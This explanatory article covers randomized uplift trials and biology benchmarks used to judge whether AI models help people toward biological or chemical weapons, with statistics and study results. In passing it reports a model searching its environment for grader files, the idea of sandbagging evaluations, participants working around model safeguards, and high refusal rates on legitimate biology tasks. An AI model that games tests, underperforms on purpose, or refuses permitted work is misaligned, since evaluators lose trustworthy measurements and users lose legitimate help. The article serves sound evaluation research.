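# Randomized trials with human participants as a test of dangerous AI capabilities

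## What does a randomized trial measure that a benchmark does not?

An uplift trial is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to work on a task with or without an AI model and compare the results. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these trials to learn whether a model would help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The method comes from medicine, and economists and other social scientists adopted it long before anyone applied it to chatbots.

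Uplift trials are one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests a model for abilities that a malicious user could exploit. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) call such evaluations a key component of AI companies' safety policies. The quickest tool is the fixed benchmark, a set of tasks with an unchanging scoring rule that evaluators can run on one model after another. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks that require an AI agent to interpret raw experimental data. (OpenAI built it to advance ordinary science, but a benchmark of dangerous knowledge is built the same way.) In red teaming, experts try to draw harmful output from a model or get past its safeguards. Evaluators also give models tools and a multi-step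 task to complete on their own. In spring 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, already planned "human uplift evaluations" alongside question sets, red teaming and tests of AI agents.

### What the person could have done anyway

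Benchmarks, red teaming and tests of models acting alone all treat the model as the thing under test. For some dangers that is right. If the worry is an AI agent that breaks into networks with nobody at the keyboard, then the agent's own performance is what evaluators need to know. But much of the worry about biological and chemical weapons concerns a person whom the model helps, and help is a comparison. A model may give a correct answer that any library also holds, in which case the reader gains little. Or it may give a correct answer that a beginner cannot put to use. The benchmark score is perfect in both cases. (Models now score so high on some benchmarks that the scores no longer separate them, a condition called saturation, but the problem here would remain on a benchmark that no model could finish.)

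In early government work, the AI Safety Institute and the security firm Trail of Bits scored models against experts on the separate steps of a cyberattack. They concluded that a model might make a novice more capable on a limited number of tasks. The institute noted that this conclusion rested on expert judgement, with no baseline of people working without a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming usually ends once harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it, and that red teamers rarely check what a motivated person could manage with a search engine.

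A novice can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers have to compare different people with and without the model. If participants choose their own group, the more motivated or skilled ones may choose the model, and their better results would not show that it helped. Random assignment is unrelated to skill, motivation, prior knowledge or any trait the researchers didn't record, so two large groups will be closely similar in all of these and differ by design only in access to the model. That similarity is the reason to attribute a difference in results to the model. The inference is weaker with smaller groups, because one group is more likely to get stronger participants by chance.

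### An imaginary trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps novices, people with little or no training in a field, carry out a laboratory task. They advertise for participants, turn away anyone who has studied biology beyond school, and ask the remaining 200 people how often they use chatbots.

A computer then draws 100 names for the model arm. It can draw separately from heavy and light chatbot users so that both arms have a similar mix. The other 100 people form the control arm. They work without the model but with ordinary internet access, since an attacker would have that too. Both arms must have the same time, pay, equipment and instructions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a study that cannot isolate the effect of the AI because the AI group also receives a structured workflow and the control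 group does not.

All participants get the same proxy task, which is harmless but needs skills similar to those of the harmful task it stands in for. Practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed advised trying the task on a few people first, because it is hard to construct a good proxy and to tell how good it is.

Participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so part of any effect may come from what they expect of AI. Graders, however, can mark each piece of work under a code number without knowing which arm of the trial it came from, which keeps their own expectations from affecting the scores.

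Before the first participant starts, the researchers write down the primary outcome, the result that will serve as the main test. Here it is the share of each arm that completes the task within the time limit. Naming it early prevents them from measuring a dozen things and reporting only the one that came out well. They also commit to counting all participants in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, even someone in the model arm who never opened the model. This preserves the random assignment, and the trial therefore estimates the effect of having access to the model, whether or not people use it.

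Some researchers dislike relying so heavily on a single yes-or-no outcome. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at several key points in a procedure and recording how people actually use the AI. A trial can do this and still have one primary outcome. Researchers can use the detailed records to explain why the arms differed, and the primary outcome helps keep them from reading into those records what they hoped to find.

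In the control arm, 10 of 100 people complete the task, compared with 20 of 100 in the model arm.

- Risk difference: 20/100 − 10/100 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.
- Risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it: 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.

("Risk" is the medical term for the probability of an outcome, good or bad.) Both figures describe the same trial, and both are rough, since with arms of this size the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from just above zero to almost 20 points. They can come apart badly when the control arm does much better or much worse:

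| Control arm, successes per 100 | Model arm, successes per 100 | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 point | 2.0 |
| 60 | 70 | 10 points | 1.17 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 points | no finite value |

If a thousand people made the attempt, the model would add 100 successes in the first row and 10 in the second, although it doubles the success rate in both. The third row resembles a skilled group, which would seem the least worrying if judged by the ratio alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that state actors may receive less relative uplift because they start from a high level, but that a modest improvement could matter more in their hands, given their specialists and equipment.

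Neither figure means much without a description of the control arm. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running these studies and found that control arms varied widely. Some had basic internet search, while others had human experts or alternative software. In the trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the control arm used another AI model. Ten novices worked with a pre-release version of the Beam model and ten with Kimi K3, a rival model, on a written plan for a biological task. This design is suited to testing whether releasing Beam would add danger when Kimi K3 is already available. The report also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but a comparison between two AI arms cannot show this because nobody in the trial worked without AI. That conclusion would need other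 evidence, such as how poor the plans were in absolute terms.

### The uplift ratio and its denominator

Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to report one main number:

U = (performance of humans with AI) / (performance of humans alone)

When performance is a success rate, U is the risk ratio, so the imaginary trial has U = 2. A value of 1 means no change, and a value below 1 means that people did worse with the model. The ratio has no unit, which its proposers count as an advantage because evaluators can compute it from accuracy, speed or a grader's marks and compare the results across studies. These comparisons are less reliable than that suggests, because adding the same number of marks to both arms changes U. If graders award 20 marks to the control arm and 40 to the model arm, U is 2. If the marking scheme also gives everyone 40 marks for a tidy layout, the scores become 60 and 80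 and U falls to 1.33, though nobody's ability has changed.

U has another problem when hardly anyone succeeds without the model. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the denominator is zero and U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat U as infinite in this case and call it a "novel-capability flag", which they think calls for the highest level of scrutiny because the model has enabled people to do a task they could not do before. The flag is sensible, since a jump from impossible to possible is what many people fear most, but one or two control participants can change the result drastically. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm, and 5 succeed with the model. U is infinite if nobody in the control arm succeeds, 5 if one person does, and 2.5 if two do, while the risk difference only falls from 5 percentage points to 4 to 3. The flag also applies whether one person or 90 succeed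 with the model, as long as nobody succeeds without it. And zero successes among 100 people does not prove that the true rate is zero, since a true rate of 3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

A high success rate in the control arm also limits how large the ratio can get. Vaccaro and colleagues mention U ≥ 5 as an example of an effect large enough to be a safety concern. If more than 20% of the control arm succeeds, no model can reach that value, because the model arm's success rate cannot exceed 100%. Reports can easily fix these problems by printing the raw counts of both arms beside the ratio.

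### Adding the model on its own

A trial with only two arms, one with the model and one without, cannot show whether participants in the model arm thought hard, asked good questions and corrected the model's errors, or just pasted in the task and copied out the reply. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend at least three conditions: humans alone (with the usual tools), the AI alone, and humans with the AI. The AI-alone condition is in effect a benchmark run on the trial's own task, so comparing it with the humans-with-AI condition shows what participants add to the model or take away from it.

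Comparing humans with AI against humans alone gives the uplift, U. Vaccaro and colleagues define a synergy ratio, S, which divides the performance of humans with AI by the better of the two solo performances. Suppose the model alone succeeds in 30 of 100 runs of the imaginary task. Then S = 20/30, or about 0.67. People still gain from the model, since U is still 2, but they succeed less often with it than it does alone. An evaluator might then worry that more practised users would close the gap. If the model alone succeeds in only 5 of 100 runs, S = 20/10 = 2, so person and model together succeed twice as often as the better of the two alone. A benchmark would rate the second model lower, yet the novices did equally well in both versions of the trial. The AI-alone condition is less useful for hands-on work, because a model without a robot cannot hold a pipette.

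### Results that are not uplift

A randomized trial can show that access to a model made people perform worse. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because it presumes an improvement, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. Models make mistakes, and beginners are poorly equipped to notice them. The AI Safety Institute warned in 2024 that wrong answers might even degrade a novice's capability, and Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report frequent incorrect advice in the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial that found no uplift. In education, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They estimate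 that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Across all courses the estimated drop was 0.29, though the statistical evidence for it was fairly weak. The loss seems to have come from a change in the students' behavior, which a test of the tutor's own knowledge could not have revealed, as their activity on the course website fell sharply.

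### Three kinds of validity

Random assignment protects a trial against one type of error but not others. Methodologists classify these errors by the kind of validity they threaten.

A trial has internal validity if access to the model caused the difference between the arms. The standard threat is cheating, where control participants secretly use the model. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted uplift trials with drug trials, in which control patients probably cannot get the drug. Suppose that 20 of the 100 control participants in the imaginary trial cheat and do as well as the model arm. The control arm would then have about 12 successes instead of 10, and the measured difference would shrink from 10 points to 8. Excluding the cheats afterwards creates another problem, because people who cheat may differ from people who do not, and chance alone would no longer determine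 who is in each arm.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability its designers want to measure. Randomization does not ensure it. If graders mark written plans, a model may raise the marks by making the prose fluent without making participants any better able to carry out the plans. A trial in which people sat a multiple-choice exam with and without a chatbot could have flawless internal validity and still provide no evidence about their ability to make weapons. Where trials come closer to the real danger than benchmarks do, the reason is the choice of task and the use of human participants.

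External validity is whether the result holds for other people, tasks, models and settings. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with AI would probably show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Both results would be correct, but only for the people tested and the time of the test. Researchers also cannot recruit the people they are most concerned about, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ from an attacker's.

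## Why did fixed benchmarks stop settling the question of danger?

For several years, AI developers could argue that a model was safe by testing its knowledge of a dangerous field and comparing its score with that of human experts, which was quicker than running a trial. If the model did clearly worse, they inferred that it probably could not give anyone expert help. Righetti, who worked on a laboratory trial in 2025, describes this practice in a February 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He explains that it no longer works because models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks.

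Expert help requires expert knowledge, so a fixed benchmark can rule out such help by showing that a model lacks the knowledge. But a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be of little use to a beginner who cannot act on its answers.

A low benchmark score is more informative than a high one. As a rough illustration, suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model would be dangerous in a novice's hands, and that a dangerous model would beat the experts 95% of the time while a harmless one would do so half the time. A score below the experts then lowers the estimate to about 2%, while a score above them raises it only to about 32%. Once practically every new model beats the experts, whether or not it is dangerous, a high score barely changes the estimate.

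### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped them develop its 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work. The questions cover troubleshooting, which people usually learn in the lab rather than from textbooks.

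Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The experts averaged 22.2%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except language models and colleagues.

The all-or-nothing marking explains much of the specialists' low score. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get a seven-statement question entirely right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, if the errors are independent). At 92% per statement, the score rises to 56%. A fairly small advantage on single statements therefore becomes a much larger one in the final score.

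OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists, even on questions from their own specialties. This result was published with the test, so the VCT could never reassure anyone about the leading models. A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions. Reflection, the company behind Beam, ran the 107 that need no images on 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, experts scored 21.1% on this subset and the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%.

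The VCT is saturated in one sense, because models have clearly passed the score below which evaluators felt able to rule out danger. A score of 56% still leaves plenty of room for improvement, and evaluators can still use the test to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

### LAB-Bench and the newer biology tests

LAB-Bench, from 2024, covers more ordinary research skills. Its multiple-choice questions test how well models interpret papers, figures and tables, search databases, find problems in protocols and work with DNA sequences. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 60.5% for 2025 models working alone.

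SecureBio has expert reference scores for several newer tests, and Reflection ran these on the same 13 open-weight models:

| Benchmark and version | Subject | Questions run | Expert reference | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, August 2025 | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology, February 2026 | Interpreting research findings, in free text | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |
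| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, July 2026 | Practical work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| VCT, revised, July 2026 | Virology troubleshooting | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |

The reference scores in the first three rows, if anything, overstate expert performance, because SecureBio says only that each figure exceeds the median or mean expert score. On the pathogen test, the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. The test can no longer rank the leading open-weight models, although all of them still get about four in ten questions wrong.

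Righetti observes that models seem to beat most such benchmarks within months. Some are beaten even sooner. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) presented a set of longer biology tasks for AI agents, and all the models tested already outperformed the median expert. Outside biology, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench, in which an agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and reproduce its results. On a corrected version of the test, GPT-5 completed 84.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex, three versions later, completed 97.4%. The usual response is to replace the benchmark with a harder one. For example, ARC-AGI, a well-known series of reasoning puzzles, is already in its third edition.

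### Scores that are too high

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the answers. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found complete LAB-Bench questions online, along with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. The researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may well include the same pages. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns about such contamination and adds that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple statistics, such as sequence length, without much biological understanding.

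Faulty questions are another problem, and they can be hard to find until models improve. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks at CORE-Bench's hardest level, including wrong reference answers and tasks that nobody could solve. They also found shortcuts in 20, such as an existing file from which an agent could read the answer without running any code. Earlier agents rarely got far enough to expose these faults.

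Some AI agents now look for information about how a test is graded. In a DNA-design task that Reflection took from ABC-Bench, Beam searched its working environment for files that might contain graders, tests or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but if a test were carelessly built, an agent could get a high score by using such files instead of solving the task.

Even a clean score can be hard to interpret. *BioTIER* (2026) criticizes existing biosecurity benchmarks for being small or narrow and says that most do not distinguish catastrophic risks from ordinary dual-use research and harmless knowledge. If a test mixes them, a model may gain ten points entirely on questions that would never help an attacker. The format is also far from how people use models. Most biology benchmarks ask for a single answer to a single prompt, whereas a real user can spend weeks on a project and return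 with follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that single answers could make a model look either more or less helpful than it would be to such a user. (They tested this by giving novices the same questions and access to several models.)

### Scores that are too low

Scores that understate a model's ability weaken the old inference more, because it treated a low score as evidence that the model lacked the ability. A model can also score low because it refuses to answer, and refusal rates vary widely. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on legitimate biology tasks and on tasks with concealed hazards. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused the legitimate tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones.

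Evaluators count these refusals differently. Liu and colleagues exclude them, so Claude Opus 4.6 received a perfect score on the DNA-design task despite refusing more than half of the attempts. It would have scored below 50% if refusals had counted as failures. On another task, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models refused every attempt and received no score. Reflection counts refusals as wrong answers on the VCT but reports two figures for World-Class Biology, where Beam scores 37.9% with refusals included, which puts it eighth, and 39.8% without them, which puts it sixth.

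When a model refuses to answer a test question, the refusal is evidence about its safeguards and what the public can get from it, but leaves what it knows unmeasured. Developers sometimes use tests of both knowledge and safeguards in one policy. xAI's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, lists the VCT among its benchmarks for biological and chemical knowledge. Yet its stated criterion for releasing a system is that it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which a highly capable model could meet by refusing.

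A model can also score low because of weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluators failed to get its best performance. Performance depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. On the corrected version of CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 completed 94.9% of the tasks in one scaffold and 51.3% in another, at the same reasoning setting. An evaluator who had tried only the second would have badly underestimated it. Vaccaro and colleagues also mention the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms during an evaluation. A low score is good evidence of safety only if the evaluators made a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance.

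### What benchmarks still do well

For the four knowledge tests in the table, Reflection put 503 questions to 13 models three times each, for a total of 19,617 answers. The questions, scoring rules and output limit were the same for every model, and no attempt affected the next. No human trial could come close to this scale and consistency. Evaluators can put the same questions to each new model without recruiting anyone, and outsiders with access to the questions can repeat the work.

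Identical conditions also let evaluators track trends. Nadgir and colleagues used the same tasks and scaffold to test GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex on CORE-Bench, so the rise in score between them is informative. Evaluators can watch for a sudden jump in a dangerous field and investigate it, and Vaccaro and colleagues hope to use such scores to predict uplift between trials. But the trends may not be specific to danger. Righetti notes that many benchmark scores seem highly correlated across fields, and Vaccaro and colleagues cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks often follow general capability, so a rising virology score may mostly reflect general improvement.

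Fixed benchmarks are still useful for models that do badly on them. If a small model scores well below experts after a serious attempt to elicit its best performance, its developer has an inexpensive and fairly good argument that it will not give novices expert help, so running a trial on every such model would be wasteful.

### Can harder tests restore the signal?

ABC-Bench is a good example of a more demanding test. Liu and colleagues gave agents software tools and set them three tasks, for which human experts had up to five hours each. A program scores the results, so the benchmark keeps the speed and consistency of a multiple-choice test. In one task the agent writes instructions for a laboratory robot, and two of the eight models did this perfectly in every run. Scores still differed considerably on the one task with no published method, where the models willing to attempt it scored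 between 39% and 78%.

The comparison with experts is less reliable. Between 9 and 13 biologists attempted each task, were paid $200 per completed task, and had average scores between 20% and 33%. Some lost marks through programming mistakes, so scoring above the median expert partly reflects being better at writing Python. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for some tasks an expert would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand instead of writing code, and they suspect that early feedback would have improved the experts' scores.

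The researchers also tried the robot task on a real machine. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the instructions, a person passed back any error messages, and all three experiments succeeded. The success rate was higher than in simulation, possibly because the model did not always check its own work there. Three runs are very few, but the result is a reason not to assume that benchmarks always exaggerate practical ability.

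Making benchmarks harder will not by itself let a low score rule out danger again. A virology test so hard that specialists scored 2% and the best model 10% might rank models for another year, but a low score on it would reassure nobody, because a novice mostly needs help with ordinary steps that the models mastered long ago. Failure is evidence of safety only if the test includes something a harmful project requires. Liu and colleagues recommend building benchmarks this way, with tasks that correspond to successive steps on a path to harm. Their own three tasks cover only some of the steps, mostly ones that an agent can complete by writing code. The physical steps are harder to test automatically, and they are where a novice's inexperience matters most.

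Nadgir and colleagues object to writing ever harder tests for a different reason, which is that a benchmark remains useful after accuracy scores reach the ceiling. When they repaired CORE-Bench by removing faulty tasks and adding new ones, the best agent still scored 100%, and several others scored 97.4%. On 19 further tasks, mostly from fields the original did not cover, the top five agents were again statistically indistinguishable. But agents with similar accuracy differed in how much computation they used and how consistently they reached the same result.

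Across repeated runs, five agents had an average success rate of 93% but an average stated confidence of only 32.1%. None of them seemed to do better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. A novice who cannot check an answer needs to know when to distrust it, so the same measurement on a virology test might be more useful than another few points of accuracy. To find out what agents add to people's work, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized experiment instead of relying on the benchmark.

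## What have trials found when participants answer questions or write plans?

In the simplest uplift trials, participants answer questions or write a plan, some with a model and some without, and experts mark the results. Trials of the models available in 2023 found no statistically significant benefit. With models from 2025, novices did far better on many biology questions. In 2026, Amazon found that an unreleased model materially improved attack plans in one of four weapons domains.

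### No clear benefit from the models of 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial at RAND, an American policy research institute. Fifteen teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Twelve teams were meant to combine a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models well. RAND assigned three of these teams to each of four fictional scenarios. One team per scenario had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. RAND made these assignments at random. The remaining three teams lacked some of this experience, and all had a model. The trial therefore produced four plans written without a model and eleven with one.

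Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws) for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so a plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get √(9 × 1) = 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. The lower score makes sense because an attack must be feasible in both respects to succeed.

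In RAND's trial, the teams with a model did not write significantly more viable plans than the teams without one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which reviews earlier trials, gives the p-value as 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as RAND's about 64% of the time.

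Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning such an attack. Four control plans are too few to support that conclusion. One strong team among the four would have raised the baseline considerably, and the researchers thought that differences between teams probably affected the scores much more than the models did. The chat records were somewhat better evidence, since the models' worrying answers mostly repeated information that was easy to find online.

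OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger and much shorter trial. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 alongside the internet. Everyone had up to five hours for five research tasks, and the typical participant finished in about three. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

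Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. The biologists may have gained more because they knew more biology or because they met fewer refusals, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. They had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. By one count, refusals (and a few technical errors) appeared in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'.

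None of the gains was statistically significant. OpenAI tested five outcomes separately for each task and each group, and the more tests researchers run, the more likely one is to look significant by luck. To account for this, OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cutoff by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, each would have to reach 0.5%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. The gain still doesn't count as significant, because researchers can't pick their main test after seeing the data, but it shows that testing many outcomes can make an effect harder to detect.

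RAND took its null result as evidence that the models could not yet help, while OpenAI, despite its own null result, thought that GPT-4 without refusals might well make it easier for experts to find dangerous information. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both trials had such serious limitations that their findings were inconclusive, and that the trials were more useful as guides for designing better ones.

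### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted tests closer to the feared scenario than a quiz. In its trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon.

The trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 had groups of only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic hired them through two contracting firms, Sepal AI and Mercor. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed, so the trial measured what the model could do and not what a member of the public could get from it. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. (Anthropic calls these trials "controlled", which does not necessarily mean that it assigned people at random.)

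Gupta and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. If the rubric had a maximum mark, the control group must have averaged less than 40% of it, because the Opus 4 group could not have scored above 100%. The ratio alone does not show how good the plans were. It would be about the same if scores rose from 10% to 25%, still a poor result, or from 39% to 99%, an almost perfect one.

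One participant's score can also change the ratios considerably, and Gupta and colleagues, who classify their analysis as descriptive, did not test the ratios for statistical significance. For example, if eight control participants averaged 30 marks out of 100 and the model group averaged 75, the ratio would be 2.5. If one of those control participants had scored 80 marks higher, the control average would have been 40 and the ratio about 1.9.

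A knowledge test from the same period found no gap between the two models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic describes 33 questions about biological weapons that Deloitte staff wrote. Both models answered 17 of them better than experts, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the trial, however, Opus 4 seemed to be much more helpful than Sonnet 4. Opus 4 may be better at guiding someone through two days of work, which a set of separate questions would not measure. But the gap in the trial could also be due to chance, and Anthropic considered the scoring of the questions unreliable because it depended on human graders.

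Anthropic reported another trial, on virology, in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, a digest of that card, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in a condition labelled "agentic Mythos Preview". The ratio is again about 2.5, but the two trials set different tasks, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview and Opus 4 are equally helpful. The digest also reports that participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6. If a critical failure is an error that would make the whole project fail, as the name suggests, then the average participant with the newer model still made several, and a plan could score well and still be unworkable.

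### Novices who outscored experts

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, tested a much wider range of tasks. They gave 57 biology novices tasks from eight sets, most of which were benchmarks that evaluators had already run on models alone. Participants in the model condition could use several leading models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude, and compare their answers. They had up to 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

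The study was effectively two experiments. In the first, ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology worked through the multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. In the second, another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, took on the long coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition. Alternation is a reasonable substitute for randomization in the first experiment, because each person serves as their own comparison and a fixed order leaves little room for favoritism. The small number of people is more worrying, because the results on six of the eight task sets come from the same ten participants, however many questions they answered.

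On most tasks the gains were very large:

| Task | Time limit | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

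Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be an odds ratio rather than a ratio of success rates. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a success rate of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to a success rate of 18%. That fits the adjusted accuracies the researchers report, about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. The increase in accuracy, a factor of about three and a half, is still big, and even the bottom of the interval would mean that accuracy more than doubled.

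Four of the task sets had scores from human experts, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, by 32.5% to 25.3%. However, the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had only 15 to 30. An expert given another hour and the same models might have done much better. The result shows that a novice with a chatbot and plenty of time can match a specialist working quickly, which is worrying, but it does not show that the novice has become as capable as the specialist.

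The longest task, which most resembles a whole project, is the exception. Participants worked through six connected parts of a virology design problem, and models gave them no significant advantage. The researchers suspect that this is because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so the control group didn't have to search the literature, which is one of the things models are best at speeding up. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that some of the uplift measured in other tasks may come from finding the right source faster. A persistent attacker with months to spare could find that source without a model. However, the task also had flaws, including a missing section in the instructions to participants, so its result is weak evidence.

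### Novices who did worse than the models they used

On most of the task sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare them, the best model working alone outscored novices who had access to several models, so those novices would have scored higher by copying its answers. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. On the molecular biology test, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%.

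They seem to have lost marks by second-guessing the models. About 83% of participants with models checked at least some of the output, and about half expressed doubts about which model to trust when answers differed. Checking is usually a good habit, but a novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may end up discarding the right one. Participants who deferred more to the models also tended to score higher. (This last finding is only a correlation, because nobody assigned participants to be more or less trusting.)

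On Humanity's Last Exam, however, assisted novices outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add more on open-ended questions. They may be right, but a few participants had found questions from the exam online, which could account for some of the advantage.

The gap between the novice and the model suggests that uplift measured today may underestimate the uplift for future users, even if the models never improve. People will get better at using them or learn to trust them on this kind of question. But a benchmark question is unusually easy to hand over to a model, because the whole problem fits into one message and the answer needs no further work. Copying the model's answers might not help as much in a project that lasts for months.

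The novices were also much too confident, though models made them somewhat better at judging their own answers. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 35% for the control group.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. They reached this figure by having a language model look for complaints about safeguards in what participants wrote about their tasks. Participants who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count toward the 89.6%, so the true share could be lower. It would have to be much lower, though, before the safeguards looked effective against these tasks.

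### Creating a plan and revising one

Amazon's trial was much larger than any of these and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Gupta and colleagues report that 527 participants wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios, some of them with a model that Amazon had not yet released. In the chemical, biological and radiological domains, participants had to have passed at least one relevant university course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear domain had no minimum course requirement. The aim was to test people who knew just enough to act on a model's advice but too little to manage without it.

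Within each domain, Amazon divided the participants into three groups:

- Group A wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- Group B wrote a plan without the model and then went home.
- Group C wrote a plan with the model from the start and also took part for only one day.

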